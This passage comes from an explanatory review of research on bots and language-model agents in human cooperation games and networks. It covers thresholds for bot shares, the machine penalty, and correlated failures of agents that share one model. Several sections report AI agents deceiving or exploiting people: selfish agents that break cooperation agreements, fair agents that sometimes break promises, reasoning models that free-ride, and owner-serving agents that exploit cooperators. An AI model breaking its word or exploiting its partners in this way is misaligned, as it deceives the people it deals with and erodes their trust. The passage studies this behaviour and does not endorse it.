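The payoffs explain both numbers. Suppose the benefit b is 3 and the cost c is 1. When a person revises their strategy, a cooperator and a defector among their neighbours compete to be copied. Each is linked to the revising person and to three other positions. If neutral bots hold a third of positions, people hold two of those three on average, so the cooperator plays three games with people, at a total cost of 3. The cooperator also receives 3 more than the defector because it has one more cooperating partner. This extra benefit equals the cost, so a third is the break-even point.

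With reciprocating bots, the cooperator pays for all four of its partners. It receives the same extra 3 from people, so the bots must supply the remaining 1. Each bot returns 3, so the cooperator needs an average of one-third of a bot among its three other partners, or one position in nine.

The general formula also covers bots that treat everyone alike. A bot that always cooperates gives b to cooperators and defectors, and one that always defects gives them nothing. Only cooperators lose c by helping the bot, so they earn c less from it than defectors do, and the requirement remains b/c > k. No number of these bots can make cooperation succeed by changing payoffs, although bots that always cooperate might still help if people copied them.

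The following table applies the two formulas to other cases.

| Neighbours | b/c | Minimum share, reciprocating bots | Minimum share, neutral bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11% | 33% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 5% | 17% |
| 10 | 3 | 26% | 78% |
| 5.4 | 2 | 39% | 77% |

The last row uses the average number of neighbours and the payoffs from the 2020 experiment. In that experiment, bots made up just under a fifth of people's neighbours, less than half the share that tit-for-tat bots would have needed. The theory therefore predicts that both tit-for-tat bots and bots that always cooperated would fail. The agreement between this prediction and the experiment is only weak support for the theory, because the links in the experiment changed and people may not have been copying successful neighbours at all.

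### When bots crowd people out

In simulations with 800 positions, four neighbours each and b/c = 3.5, cooperation was highest when bots held 40–50% of positions and declined when they held more. The best share was smaller for reciprocating bots than for neutral ones.

Large numbers of bots harm cooperation because they separate cooperators from one another, so clusters of cooperators cannot form or grow. They also separate defectors from cooperators the defectors might have copied. A person with only one human neighbour can copy only that neighbour, whatever that neighbour earned. If everyone has four neighbours, 31% of people have at most one human neighbour when bots hold half of the positions, and 82% do when bots hold 80%. Payoffs then have little influence on which behaviour spreads, and the cooperation rate drifts back towards 50%.

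Reciprocating bots also raise cooperation much more than neutral ones. For the simulated network, the formula gives long-run cooperation of 42% without bots, about 56% with the best share of neutral bots, and about 78% with the best share of reciprocating bots. Reaching the 78% level would require nearly as many bots as people, whereas in the 2020 experiment a single bot raised cooperation by suggesting changes to people's links.

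### Positions and payoffs

Fu and colleagues placed bots at random, but the 2017 experiment suggests that bots' positions can determine whether they help at all. On a network with hubs, a few well-placed bots might be as effective as many placed at random, though a faulty bot at a hub would also do more damage. Fu and colleagues also simulated agents running on language models, some placed at random and some at hubs, and again found both a minimum share of agents and a best share. The "people" in these simulations were still programs that imitated successful neighbours.

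Real people may not respond to earnings as the theory assumes. In the Aragón experiment, students responded to how many of their partners cooperated and ignored who earned more. In the theory, a reciprocating bot helps by making cooperators richer, which would not influence such people. They might respond directly to the bot's cooperation, but that is a different mechanism with different thresholds. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that people may revise their behaviour in other ways, and they have not tested their minimum shares on people.

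The formulas also assume weak selection, meaning that earnings only slightly affect who gets copied. In the simulations, a neighbour who out-earned another by four times the reward for mutual cooperation was only 0.8% more likely to be copied. Under this assumption, a bot's effect depends only on how much more or less it gives cooperators than defectors, so a bot that gives everyone the same bonus has the same effect as a neutral one.

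When people copied high earners more consistently in the simulations of *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024), bots that gave their neighbours a bonus failed to sustain cooperation in a harder dilemma and made other bots less effective. Bots that gave nothing or lowered payoffs still helped. Bots around a cluster of cooperators could also displace other cooperators, which lowered the cluster's earnings and exposed it to defectors. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) found that, in a related model of fair bargaining, fairness prevailed under strong selection only when there were a substantial number of AI agents.

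### The machine penalty

The theory also assumes that people play with bots as they would with people. Many experiments have found that people cooperate less with partners they believe to be machines, a difference researchers call the machine penalty.

Machines may also play differently from people, so Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, kept the partners human and changed only what participants believed about them. Nearly 2,000 people in groups of four could contribute tokens to a common pool in each of 20 rounds. Some groups knew that everyone was human, while in others each person was falsely told that the other three were machines. People who were told this contributed less, by 2.4 to 4.0 tokens per round (95% confidence interval).

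The penalty disappeared when people could both reward and punish one another, but not when they could do only one of these. It also did not appear when participants believed that only one or two of their partners were machines. This second finding is relevant to mixed networks, where most people would have both human and machine neighbours, but it comes from an exploratory comparison.

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) studied 236 people who played in groups of three people and one bot. Calling the bot an AI instead of a human changed contributions by less than 5 tokens out of a possible 100. Whether the bot contributed everything or nothing also made little difference. Participants saw only the group's total contributions, so they could not tell what the bot had done. People may penalise machines less when they cannot identify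 a machine's actions, but a bot also has little chance to set an example when its actions are hidden.

Disclosing which players are bots matters more in two-player games than in networks. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency-efficiency tradeoff in human-machine cooperation* (Bonnefon, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, 2019) found that bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were bots. In the 2020 network experiment, telling people which neighbours and which offers came from bots did not weaken the effect. An offer to leave a defector is useful whoever makes it, and accepting it requires no generosity towards the bot.

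A penalty, where people cooperate less with bots than with each other, would raise the number of bots the theory requires. If people who cooperate with each other never cooperate with reciprocating bots, the bots give nothing to anyone. They then act as neutral bots, and the minimum share of bots in the example rises from 1/9 to 1/3. If cooperators cooperate with bots half the time, the share rises only to 1/6. These figures are calculated from the formula and are not measurements.

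### Agents that people treat as partners

Language models can talk to their partners, which may reduce the penalty. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Partners exchanged four messages before choosing. Some students played with other students and some with agents running on GPT-4. Half of the groups knew for certain whether their partners were machines. Instructions made the agents cooperative, selfish or fair. Fair agents considered both their own interest and the common interest, but gave their own slightly more weight.

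Students cooperated with fair agents about as often as they did with one another, but significantly less often with cooperative agents and even less often with selfish ones. The cooperative agents kept every promise, which seems to have tempted some students to exploit them. Fair agents occasionally broke a promise, mainly to avoid risk or an unequal outcome.

Wang and colleagues link the success of fair agents to these occasional breaches, because people cooperated most with agents that sometimes broke promises. That link is a correlation, since the experiment varied the agents' whole persona and not the number of broken promises. The comparison showed no significant difference, but this does not prove that the penalty was zero.

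*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, in longer relationships. Its 234 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. Participants cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds without communication, 84% when they could chat once before starting, and 85% when they could chat before every round. When they could chat before every round with other people, they cooperated about 8 percentage points less than with the AI.

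The experiment had no human pairs without chat, so it cannot show how large a penalty the conversation removed. It does show a change in strategy. When chatting every round, 40% of people cooperated with the AI whatever it did, compared with 15% who did so with a human partner. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against people, at 40%, but was absent against the AI. (These shares are estimates, since an AI that rarely defects gives people few chances to show how they would retaliate.)

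### Agents that serve their owners

Unconditional cooperation is safe with an agent that cooperates, but an agent that tries to earn as much as possible for its owner would exploit it. The bots in Shirado and Christakis's experiments had no such owner, and those in Fu and colleagues' theory are meant to promote cooperation. A company's sales agent or a person's negotiating agent usually has the narrower aim of benefiting its owner.

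Wang and colleagues' selfish agents agreed to cooperate about as often as people did, but then often broke the agreements. The students cooperated far less with these agents than with each other. On a network where people must treat all their neighbours alike, such an agent could also make people defect against one another, though the experiment tested only pairs.

In the theory, agents that always defect do not lower the required b/c, so replacing reciprocating agents with the same number of selfish ones removes the benefit the reciprocating agents provided. Agents can be selfish even if their owners don't explicitly ask for it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that language models trained to reason became free-riders in public goods games, although most of the newer models that Huynh and colleagues tested contributed a fair share.

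An owner can also affect cooperation between people through an agent that never takes anything for itself. The bots that offered new links to cooperators were generous players, yet cooperation fell sharply in their groups. A platform that profits from connections might make the same kind of offer to increase the number of links, without intending to help defectors.

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a 2023 experiment in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to give way to each other. Steering assistance made the drivers less likely to take turns, and the effect continued after the assistance was switched off. The assistance replaced some of the effort through which drivers would otherwise have learned to reciprocate.

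Yasseri and colleagues also review evidence that delegation can make dishonesty easier, because a machine may carry out instructions that a human representative would refuse. People seem to expect selfishness from delegated decisions. According to PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), participants in five games cooperated less when they knew that another person's decision came from ChatGPT, which caused both players to lose money. People may therefore distrust an agent that acts for an owner even when it would cooperate.

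### One model in many positions

A developer can run thousands of agents on the same model, so agents in different positions may not be independent. This matters when they fail, because many could fail in the same way at once. It need not matter while they work as intended, since all the reciprocating bots in Fu and colleagues' theory already follow one rule.

Suppose a network of 800 positions has 160 reciprocating agents (20%), with k = 4 and b/c = 3. Cooperation needs at least 89 of them. If each agent has an independent 10% chance of turning selfish, about 16 will do so, and the chance of losing 72 or more, which would leave too few, is negligible. If all the agents instead run on one model, and a faulty update has a 10% chance of turning it selfish, the average number of failures is still 16, but there is a 10% chance that all 160 agents fail at once and leave cooperation without the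 number it needs.

No experiment described here measured such a failure among people, but several findings make it plausible. Wang and colleagues' agents ran on the same model with the same game instructions, and changing the persona was enough to make agents that had nearly always cooperated mostly defect. A shared instruction affected what many agents wrote on Moltbook, and the persona result suggests that one could also affect whether agents cooperate. Anwar and Georgalos cite evidence that language models vary less in their strategies than people do.

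A person surrounded by five agents that run on the same model may have fewer independent partners than it seems. If the person takes the agents' agreement as five separate signs that cooperation is normal, or that it has ended, they could be responding to a single model's tendency. Yasseri and colleagues raise a similar concern about groups that make decisions together, where several contributions from AI may add less diversity than one would expect from their number. Agents that share a model can still differ. Wang and colleagues' fair and selfish agents varied within each type, and agents also receive different messages and work for different owners.
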